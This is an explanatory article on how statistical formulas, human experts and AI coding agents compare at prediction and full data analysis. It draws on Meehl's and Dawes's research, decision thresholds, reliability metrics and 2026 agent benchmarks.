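# Machines and humans as data analysts: speed, accuracy and who answers for the result

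## What is compared when a machine and a person analyse the same data?

Data analysis turns recorded observations into conclusions and decisions, such as whether a treatment works, what a company is worth or which insurance claims to examine more closely. For a long time people did this by reading files and judging what they found. Since the 1920s researchers have also compared written formulas with professionals on the same cases. Statistical models now score loan applicants and card payments, and language models write and run whole analyses. "Analysing data" covers several jobs, and a machine that beats experts at one may be useless at another, so there is no single answer to whether machines do it better than people.

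### Three tasks

The narrowest job is to predict an outcome for one case from variables that somebody has already chosen and recorded. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact or a future outcome, often a probability, such as a 30% chance that a prisoner will reoffend. The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms for comparing people and formulas at this job in a 1954 book, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows how narrow those terms were. The question has a short list of possible answers, the person and the formula work from the same fixed, machine-readable data, and the score is an average over many cases. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The studies that followed, well over a hundred of them, are therefore evidence about prediction and little else.

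In an open-ended analysis, the analyst starts with a question and a dataset, and must decide which cases to keep, which variables and method to use, and how to express the uncertainty. Each decision with more than one defensible option is an analytic choice. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, illustrate these choices with a database of pregnancies. Once people have supplied the inputs, the outcomes and a measure of success, an algorithm can predict which infants will die at least as well as an expert can. But to estimate how much smoking in pregnancy raises infant mortality, the analyst must adjust for other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as alcohol use and access to prenatal care. The analyst must not adjust for birthweight, although it correlates strongly with both smoking and death, because smoking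 itself affects birthweight. Adjusting for it can lead the analyst to conclude wrongly that smoking benefits small babies.

An analyst cannot tell from the correlations alone which variable to leave out. Hernán and colleagues concluded that an algorithm without causal knowledge will get this wrong, and that no score computed from the data can confirm that the causal estimate is correct. The first point applies less to a language model, which has trained on a good deal of epidemiology, but the second applies to any analyst, human or machine.

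A decision is a choice of action. It depends on a prediction, but also on how much harm each kind of error would do and on what the action would change. Hernán and colleagues point out that a previous stay in hospital helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but refusing to admit patients would not reduce deaths. Sometimes a prediction is enough. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, so the only open question is whether it will rain.

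### Three kinds of machine

A fixed formula is a procedure that people write down in advance. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built an early one for the Illinois parole board, in a study of 3,000 parolees published in 1928. He took 21 factors, including age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and for each man counted those that expert opinion considered favourable or unfavourable, giving every factor the same weight (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

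A trained model gets its weights from past cases. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, work with logistic regression, a standard model of this kind, which gives a payment with recorded features $x$ a fraud probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta^{T}x)}}.$$

Training is a search for the values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ that best fit payments whose true status is already known. Larger models have many more weights and a more complicated formula, but a finished model, like Burgess's count, turns the variables of one case into one prediction. Both are mechanical rules, which are explicit procedures that always give the same prediction for the same inputs. The alternative is expert judgement, where a person weighs the information in their head.

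An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and continues until it delivers a result. It can do the open-ended analysis and may fit a trained model as part of it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), for example, compares estimates from two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with estimates from human research teams on seven outcomes concerning social policy. A language model that only answers a prompt differs from an agent, so *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a ten-day data science competition with 29 teams, scores direct prompting and autonomous coding tools as separate baselines.

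An agent can take different steps and reach different answers on two runs of the same task, so it is not a mechanical rule. Even with the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words turned off, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can change the output. However, anyone can rerun the script an agent has written, with its random seed fixed, and get the same numbers. A reviewer can therefore check the script even if the agent would not write it the same way again.

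The output of a formula, a model or an agent becomes a decision only when somebody attaches an action to it, such as blocking every payment with a fraud probability above 10%. An agent could also propose the cut-off, but somebody still has to accept the costs of missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments.

### Measures of performance

Most measures compare a result with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Consistency is the exception, and needs only repeated runs.

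| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that match the ground truth | A model classifies 90 of 100 claims correctly: 90% |
| False positive | A flagged case without the outcome | An honest claim that the model flags as fraud |
| False negative | An unflagged case with the outcome | A fraudulent claim that goes through |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 claims with a stated fraud risk of 20%, about 20 are fraudulent |
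| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared error | Errors of €1 and €7 give √((1 + 49)/2) = €5 |
| Coverage | Share of uncertainty intervals that contain the true value | 95 of 100 intervals contain it: 95% |
| Consistency | Agreement between repeated runs of the same task | Five runs on the same data all find that the drug works |

Accuracy, calibration and consistency can each mislead when used alone. If 2 claims in 100 are fraudulent, a rule that never flags anything is 98% accurate but catches no fraud. A rule that gives every claim a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not separate fraudulent claims from honest ones. An agent can also be perfectly consistent by making the same mistake five times.

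Averages cause a more serious problem because they can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose two analysts each value 100 claims. One is €10 out on every claim, while the other is exactly right on 99 and €1,000 out on the last. Their average absolute error is the same, €10, but a count of exact answers strongly favours the second analyst. Root mean square error (RMSE) favours the first, at €10 against €100, because squaring gives large errors more weight. But an RMSE of €100 could come from one error of €1,000 or a hundred errors of €100, and only the full list of errors shows which.

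In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with human statisticians on a task from a 2016 competition. Each team in the competition had written one script to estimate a treatment effect in 7,700 datasets, without access to the data. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the same written instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 scripts. Three failed to run, and eight had root-mean-square errors (RMSE) comparable to those of the middle-ranking human entries. Five others had RMSE values of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome, on a scale where 0.8 already counts as a large effect. All five would have passed a test that checked only whether the code ran, as would 85% of the scripts overall.

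In that experiment, one of the two worst scripts came close to the ideal 95% coverage, but only because its intervals were tens of billions of standard deviations wide. Intervals that wide contain the true value but are uninformative, which is why Perrett and colleagues report interval length alongside coverage. These figures come from one model on one task, working from instructions alone. An agent that ran its own code would at least have detected the three crashes, and perhaps the absurd magnitudes too.

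An agent's average success rate does not show how consistently it solves each task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the average share of runs that succeed from the share of tasks that succeed on every run. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks five times. One always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two, while the other solves every task four times out of five. Both average 80%, but the share of tasks solved on every run is 80% for the first agent and 0% for the second. The first agent's user can learn which two tasks not to give it, whereas the second agent's user has to check every result.

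In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If the agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on benchmarks of general assistant work and simulated customer service, and found that consistency remained low even as accuracy rose. Neither benchmark tests statistical analysis, so the results don't show how consistent agents would be at it, but they are a reason to repeat runs when agents analyse data.

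Rabanser and colleagues also keep harmful violations out of their overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids a composite score altogether. It recommends that testers report the frequency and severity of errors, and set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

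### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a model gives an insurance claim a 20% chance of being fraudulent, and an investigation costs €50. If investigating a fraudulent claim recovers the whole loss $L$, then an investigation brings in $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of fraud. It pays when $pL$ exceeds the cost $c$, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

For a €400 loss, the threshold is 50/400, or 12.5%. The claim's predicted probability of 20% is above that, so the insurer should investigate, spending €50 to recover €80 on average. For a €200 loss, the threshold is 25% and the average recovery is only €40, so the insurer should not investigate. The same prediction supports opposite decisions because the losses differ, and a more accurate model would not change that.

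This is a special case of the rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for any choice between two options with known costs. Under that rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 payment that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and costs €10 to check. The payment is probably legitimate, but letting it through costs €100 on average, so the bank should stop it and call the customer.

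The arithmetic is correct only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If the model gives claims a 20% probability of fraud but only 10% of them are fraudulent, each investigation of a €400 claim recovers €40 on average and loses the insurer €10. This loss can occur even if the model ranks claims perfectly from least to most suspicious.

It also needs the right costs, which people often get wrong. Elkan criticises the cost table published with a well-known set of German credit data, which assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing either customer leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the two costs should have been equal. The insurer's €50 leaves out the effect of an investigation on an honest claimant, who waits for the money and may resent the suspicion. Someone has to decide whether to count that effect and how much weight to give it.

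Finally, the example assumes that the effect of acting is known. If investigations recover only half the loss, the threshold for the €400 claim doubles to 25% and the decision reverses. In social programmes, the effect often varies from person to person. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) contrasts choosing people by their risk with choosing them by how much the action would improve their outcome. For example, a scheme to prevent eviction might have one place for two tenants. Help would cut the first tenant's risk from 60% to 55% and the second's from 30% to 10%. Choosing by risk gives the place to the first tenant, though the second would gain four times as much.

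### What it means to guarantee a correct result

When people ask whether a machine or an expert can guarantee a correct analysis, they may want a mathematical proof, evidence from tests, or someone who will answer for the result.

Proofs in statistics describe how a procedure behaves under stated assumptions. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) gives one common form, in which the procedure's expected loss stays below a given bound for every state of the world in a specified set. Some methods for constructing intervals also come with a proof of coverage that holds under stated assumptions. Such proofs are worth having, but they cannot show that the real world meets their assumptions or that the analyst asked the right question.

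Sosa and Betancourt prove that if two states of the world produce exactly the same data but have different true answers, no method can reliably find the right answer in both, however much of that data it has. Suppose 10% of a population test positive for a disease, on a test that never gives a false positive. The disease may affect 10% of people and the test catch every case, or it may affect 20% and the test catch half. Neither a statistician nor an AI agent can determine which is true from more results of the same test, but they might be able to with outside information about the test.

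Tests measure how often a procedure is right on cases with known answers. Their results support confidence in the tested version on similar cases, and that support weakens as the version or the cases change. Rabanser and colleagues warn that good reliability scores are not enough to justify deployment, since a consistent and well-calibrated agent can still pursue the wrong goal.

Accountability is a duty to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Sosa and Betancourt expect that future AI systems may contribute to every part of an analysis, but argue that even a very capable system cannot give itself the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Accountability provides a remedy when a result is wrong. An insurer that accepts this duty owes a customer whose claim was wrongly refused an explanation and the money, even if its model passed every test.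 The duty makes a result more likely to be right only by giving someone a reason to check it.

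## Does a formula or an expert predict individual cases better?

Researchers have tested prediction of individual cases more than any other task in data analysis. In studies comparing formulas with experts, the formula has usually been at least as accurate, and the experts have been clearly more accurate in only a small share.

### Collecting information and combining it

Meehl's 1954 book distinguished between collecting information and combining it into a prediction, which professionals tend to treat as one task. Psychologists collect information by interviewing, testing and observing people. Meehl compared people with formulas only on how well they combined information, and a formula may still depend on people to collect all the information it uses.

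Grove and Meehl illustrate the division with a 1941 study in which a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff supplied the items, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on earlier studies. The scale still correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Staff also judged the outcomes, which probably raised the psychiatrists' measured accuracy.

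*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

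Burgess's parole study had shown something similar in 1928. Of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour, one reoffended, and of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Recht sets Burgess's count beside the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to succeed on parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the count. When they expected him to fail, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the count. The psychiatrists also called some men uncertain, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone. (Grove and Meehl, who mention three psychiatrists, give them a slight edge on the successes.)

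By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons. Meehl counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction to its statistics made it a tie, so the experts had won none.

### How often experts win

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover most of the later evidence. The broadest, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), includes 136 studies of human health and behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violations. It found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average.

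The conditions, if anything, favored the experts. In most of the studies they had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never used more information than they had. However, the researchers excluded comparisons in which experts could skip the hard cases while the formula was applied to every case.

The researchers converted every result to a common scale and counted a win only when the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that test, the formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and 64 were ties. In other analyses of the same material, the formula had a substantial advantage in as few as 33% of studies, and the experts in as many as 16%.

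Ties were therefore as common as wins for the formula. Grove and Meehl would count ties as wins for the formula because it usually costs less, but a lower cost doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

The researchers looked for a pattern in when experts beat the formula and found none. The eight studies in which experts did better came from no particular field or profession, and Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' additional information. Years of training and experience made little difference to how experts fared against the formula. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview.

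*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) compared mental health practitioners with statistical methods, using 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. According to Recht's summary of those comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the practitioner. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information, so 13% is a poor guide to any single clinic. Doctors also cannot easily tell how general findings of this kind apply to their own practice, according to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*.

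*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. It measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
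| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations concerned, and many had seen more of the applicant's file than the formula used. The correlation between predicted and actual job performance was still more than 50% higher for the formula than for the experts.

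That lead may be overstated, because a fitted formula does better on the cases used to set its weights than on new ones. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in several ways. Their strictest correction eliminated the formula's advantage on two of the five outcomes but did not put the experts ahead on either. In the uncorrected results, experts had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students rated by faculty members.

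### Why formulas do better

Experts lose accuracy when they treat similar cases differently. Suppose a formula scores two prisoners' risk of reoffending at 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and that this ranking is correct. A parole officer weighs the facts exactly as the formula does, but fatigue, mood or the previous case is equally likely to raise or lower each score by 2 points. The officer's scores for the two prisoners are then equally likely to be 8 and 6, 8 and 2, 4 and 6, or 4 and 2. In one of these four cases, 4 and 6, the officer ranks the safer prisoner as the more dangerous.

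Psychologists measure this loss with the lens model, a framework from the 1950s that compares how a judge uses the facts with how the facts relate to the outcome. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give its central equation:

$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. $R_e$ is the correlation that the best weighted sum of the recorded facts would achieve. $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, or how closely the predictions follow a fixed weighted sum. $G$ is the agreement between the judge's typical weights and the best ones, and $C$ stands for any insight that a weighted sum misses.

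On a task where the best formula's correlation with the outcome is 0.5 ($R_e = 0.5$), a judge with good weights ($G = 0.9$), middling consistency ($R_s = 0.7$) and no special insight ($C = 0$) would reach 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.32. Imperfect weights account for 0.05 of the shortfall, and inconsistency for the rest. To match the formula, the judge would need a $C$ of about 0.3. Kuncel and colleagues report that $C$ was typically zero or very small in earlier research.

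People find it hard to get the weights right. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with an entrance examination score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would let a high score make up for lower grades, or the reverse, but few know how many examination points a tenth of a grade point is worth. A regression estimates this from how well earlier students did.

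That requires feedback, which a fitted formula gets from every past case in its data. People often get very little. Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which the judges learned how accurate they had been, reasoning that this rarely happens in working life. The feedback people do get can mislead them. In another of Dawes's examples, a waiter expects a table to tip badly, gives it less attention and receives a small tip, which seems to confirm his judgement. An admissions officer sees how the accepted students do but not how the rejected ones would have done, just as a court never learns how a defendant it jailed would have behaved on bail.

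### Equal weights

If the advantage came mainly from finding the best weights, a formula with crude weights should do badly. Dawes tested this with data from several earlier studies. He put the variables on a common scale, so that a typical difference in grades counted as much as a typical difference in test scores. He set each variable to raise or lower the prediction as anyone familiar with the subject would expect, then gave the variables either equal or random weights. The table shows average correlations with the outcome. The last column is for regression weights tested on cases that were not used to calculate them.

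| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

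Formulas with equal weights predicted better than the average judge on every task, and better than formulas with fitted weights on every task except the diagnoses. Even formulas with random weights predicted better than the judges.

The reason is that different weighted sums of the same variables tend to agree. Suppose the best formula is $2X + Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The correlation of $X + Y$ with it is

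$$\frac{2+1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.95.$$

A formula that wrongly weights the two variables equally therefore keeps 95% of the best formula's correlation with the outcome. Giving a variable the wrong sign lowers the correlation far more.

A small sample can also make fitted weights inaccurate. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per variable to reliably beat equal weights on new cases. In the diagnostic study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, fitted weights clearly beat equal weights. The grade data covered only 90 students, with 10 variables each, or nine students per variable.

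Equal weighting requires variables on a common scale. Otherwise, an examination score in the hundreds would far outweigh a grade between 3 and 4. Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas in their much larger collection of studies. Somebody also has to choose the variables and know whether higher values of each predict a higher or lower outcome. In Dawes's account this is the expert's real contribution, and no choice of weights makes up for leaving out a variable that matters.

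### A model of the judge

The "models of the judges" in the table come from a procedure psychologists call bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. A researcher fits a regression to an expert's past predictions, without using the true outcomes. The resulting formula approximates the weight the expert typically gives each piece of information. The researcher then uses it to predict new cases in the expert's place.

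A model of an expert's judgments can predict better than the expert because it leaves out the expert's inconsistency. In the lens equation, the model's correlation with the outcome is $G R_e$. For the judge in the earlier example, that is 0.45, compared with 0.32 for the judge's own predictions. Dawes reports that such models beat 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at diagnosis and all the Illinois students who predicted grades.

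He knew of one published exception. The researcher Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers predicted correctly for 74% of the firms, and their models for 72%. Lewis Goldberg, who had run the study of clinical psychologists, then reanalysed the data. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their own loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave correct predictions for 80% of the firms.

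Later evidence suggests that the gain is smaller for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann examined 52 tasks from 35 studies, and a model of the judge outperformed the judge in 42 of them. The average improvement in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. An employer who replaced an experienced recruiter with a model of that recruiter might notice no difference.

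A model of an expert's judgment can predict well without having captured the expert's wisdom. In the studies Dawes compared, random weights with the right signs did about as well as these models, or better. Most of the benefit came from applying some sensible rule consistently.

### The broken leg and other objections

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on formulas. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. No formula can include a variable for every such accident, and people are good at noticing them.

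Meehl did not deny this. As Recht recounts, he replied that anyone who claims to spot exceptions should count how often they are right. On a yes-or-no question, departing from the formula means giving the opposite answer, so it improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases treated as exceptions. An expert who knows of a real broken leg will easily be right that often, but one who only feels that somebody is different may not be. The meta-analyses suggest that such feelings are often wrong, because most of the experts had extra information but generally did not predict better than the formula.

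A more philosophical objection is that group statistics don't apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from that group has an 80% chance of reoffending, since he will either reoffend or not. When doctors made a similar objection, the statistician Bradford Hill replied that if every patient is truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no use either. An expert who learns from past cases is also generalising from a group, usually a smaller one with less careful records.

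Others object that the formulas predict poorly in absolute terms. A dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 for the formula, against 0.2 for the admissions committee, didn't matter because twice nothing is nothing. Dawes replied that the formula accounts for 16% of the variation in outcomes and the committee for 4%. He saw no reason to think anyone could predict the other 84%, given how much chance there is in a young person's career. The dean was comparing the formula with perfect prediction, which was not an available alternative.

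The worry about changing circumstances is a stronger objection. A formula fitted to past cases may go wrong when the jobs or the people change, and an expert might notice sooner. Kuncel and colleagues answer that the main dimensions of job performance have stayed stable for decades, and that weighted sums still work when the best weights change a good deal. If circumstances did shift, an expert could revise the weights and still use the formula to add up the scores. Recht is more concerned, because technology companies retrain their models constantly to keep them accurate, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. They may both be right about their own fields, and the only way to tell whether a field is stable enough for a fixed formula is to keep checking predictions against new outcomes.

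### Does scoring on average decide the contest?

Recht argues that Meehl's result should surprise nobody, because the rules of the comparison almost guarantee it. His argument starts by grouping together everyone with the same recorded data $x$. Let $q_x$ be the share of that group who have the outcome, such as reoffending. A method that uses only $x$ must give everyone in the group the same prediction $p$, and its average score within the group is

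$$q_x S(p,1) + (1-q_x)S(p,0),$$

where $S(p,1)$ is the score for predicting $p$ when the outcome happens and $S(p,0)$ the score when it does not. Whatever the scoring rule, the best $p$ depends only on $q_x$, which is a statistic. With the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), the best prediction is exactly $q_x$.

Suppose a group of prisoners have identical records and 30% of them reoffend. Predicting 30% for each man gives an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An expert with no further information relies on intuition and predicts 10% for some men and 50% for others. If both groups reoffend at the same rate, the expert scores 0.25, so the distinctions he drew made his predictions worse.

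Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of score determines which method is best. The argument is valid, but it doesn't prove that a formula must beat an expert. Nobody knows $q_x$ in advance, and a formula can only estimate it from past cases. An expert who knows something relevant that is missing from $x$ can also beat the best possible prediction from $x$ alone. Many experts in the studies had such facts, but the facts seldom helped, which is a finding about people that no theorem could have established.

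His argument is stronger as a warning about how narrow Meehl's comparison is. A doctor or trial judge may care about benefits that the score leaves out, and the average over everybody else may matter little to the person whose case it is. These are reasons to be careful about which questions to turn into predictions of this kind, but they do not show that an expert would predict better once a question has that form.

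### Untrained people against a risk tool

A dispute over criminal justice shows how much the conditions of a comparison matter. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited people online to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Participants saw only seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex and criminal history, and learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

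Their pooled answers were correct about 67% of the time, and COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, did as well as the crowd. This seemed to reflect badly on the commercial tool, but it reflects less badly on mechanical rules in general, since Dawes's results suggest that a very simple formula should keep up with a complicated one.

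Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the comparison under varied conditions. People again did about as well as the algorithms when they had few facts and immediate feedback. The algorithms did better when there was no feedback or the list of risk factors was longer.

Conditions in court look more like those in which people did worse. A judge has a thick file and may learn what a defendant went on to do only years later, or never. However, neither experiment tested judges, and both measured only predictions, so they do not show whom a court should release.

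### Forecasting without a fixed file

Everyone in these studies began with a prepared file, but many predictions do not come with one. To predict whether a central bank will raise interest rates before December, a forecaster must decide what to read, how much to trust it and when to stop looking. There may also be no table of similar cases for fitting a formula's weights.

Forecasting tournaments score such predictions after the event, often with the Brier score. The strongest human entrants, called superforecasters, have an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Language models can now enter too. Organisers have to ask about events that have not happened yet, because a model's training data may contain the answers to older questions.

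The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a tournament that puts the same questions to language models and people. In its first results, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues published in 2024, superforecasters clearly outperformed the best language model. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By then the models had overtaken members of the public. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to early 2028.

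That date was a projection. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and developers have released much stronger models since, so its score is weak evidence of who forecasts better now. The scores also don't show why the superforecasters led in 2025. They may have been better at finding evidence, which would fit Dawes's view of what experts are good at, or better at turning the same evidence into a probability. To separate the two, an organiser could give both sides the same documents for half of the questions and let them search freely for the rest.

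## Can AI agents carry out a whole analysis as well as trained analysts?

A whole analysis involves framing a question, preparing the data, choosing a method, writing the code and interpreting the output. In tests published in 2026, AI agents did well at drafting plans and rerunning other people's code. They were much less reliable at turning a plan into correct code, and many of their mistakes produced plausible numbers and no error message. Trained analysts make such mistakes too, but most of these tests did not have people do the same task for comparison.

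### Framing a question and planning the analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) scored one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on every step of an analysis. It used records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Another team had already published an analysis of these records with its code, so the researchers had reference numbers for comparison. They ran the model 27 times. In nine runs it had to propose research questions from the data alone, in nine it wrote a plan for a given aim and carried it out, and in nine it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

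The model proposed 18 questions. Two graders with experience of eye research gave them average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. The more original questions tended to need information missing from the hospital's file. For example, questions about ethnic differences in outcomes needed data on patients' social circumstances.

In all nine plans, the model chose suitable methods from survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, such as an eye regaining good vision. A junior researcher could have started work from most of the plans. The researchers did not ask any doctors to write questions or plans under the same conditions, so the grades show competent work but do not compare the model with people.

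### Finding and preparing the data

The first errors appeared when the model selected which eyes to include. In seven of the nine runs where it followed its own plan, its code left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the main analysis because it used "greater than" where the published analysis used "greater than or equal to". This hardly changed the estimated median time to good vision. When the researchers' plan spelled out who was eligible, seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes.

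The Moorfields file was already clean, which is unusual. Analysts often have to search long manuals to learn what each column means. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this part of the job with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with known answers. Its 505 questions come from official reports on 17 US national surveys. Agents received the raw data and the survey documentation, which averaged 263,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They had to find the right variables and population, as well as the survey weights, which correct for some groups being more likely than others to take part. The earlier data-analysis benchmarks listed in the paper supply at most about 5,200 tokens per question, so they largely leave out this step.

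The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, answered about 69% of the questions correctly. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 53% correctly. Li and colleagues attribute part of GPT-5's lead to the survey conventions it had learned, which often let it predict a variable's name before looking it up.

The scoring was lenient on small numbers. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the published figure or within one unit of it, whichever allowed more. If a survey reported that 4% of people had a condition, an answer of 3% would pass. The benchmark also has no human score, because its correct answers come from the official reports, which makes the experts who wrote them right by definition. Nobody measured how often another trained analyst would have matched them.

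### Choosing a method and writing the code

Perrett and colleagues tested the next two steps by having ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a 2016 statistics competition. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had originally entered it. Every dataset combined the same 58 background variables from a real study with a simulated treatment and outcome. Each script had to estimate the average effect of the treatment on the people who received it. The model's results depended heavily on the method it chose.

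| Scripts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Causal forest, from an established package | Errors comparable to those of middle-ranking human entries, but low coverage |
| 4 | Weighting, written from scratch | Larger errors than most human entries |
| 5 | Weighting, written from scratch | Root-mean-square errors from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations |
| 3 | Various | Did not run |

Weighting adjusts for the differences that usually exist between people who receive a treatment and those who do not. The script first estimates each person's probability $p$ of receiving the treatment. It then counts each untreated person $p/(1-p)$ times, so that the untreated group comes to resemble the treated one. An untreated person with an estimated probability of 0.5 counts once, one with 0.9 counts nine times, and one with 0.999999999 counts about a billion times.

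Most of the weighting scripts were attempts at a "doubly robust" version of the method. This version also predicts what would have happened to each treated person without the treatment, and corrects the result with the weighted prediction errors of untreated people. In large samples it gives the right answer if either the model of treatment or the model of outcomes is right.

The instructions included a warning that the relationships in the data could be nonlinear to varying degrees, but the scripts used linear models for both treatment and outcomes. Both models could therefore be wrong at once, and the method protects against only one being wrong. The worst script also applied the weights to treated people instead of untreated ones. Treated people tend to have high probabilities of treatment, and therefore very large weights. The two worst scripts put no limit on these probabilities, which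 probably explains their errors in the billions. Another script capped them at 0.99, so no person's weight could exceed 99, and its errors were not extreme.

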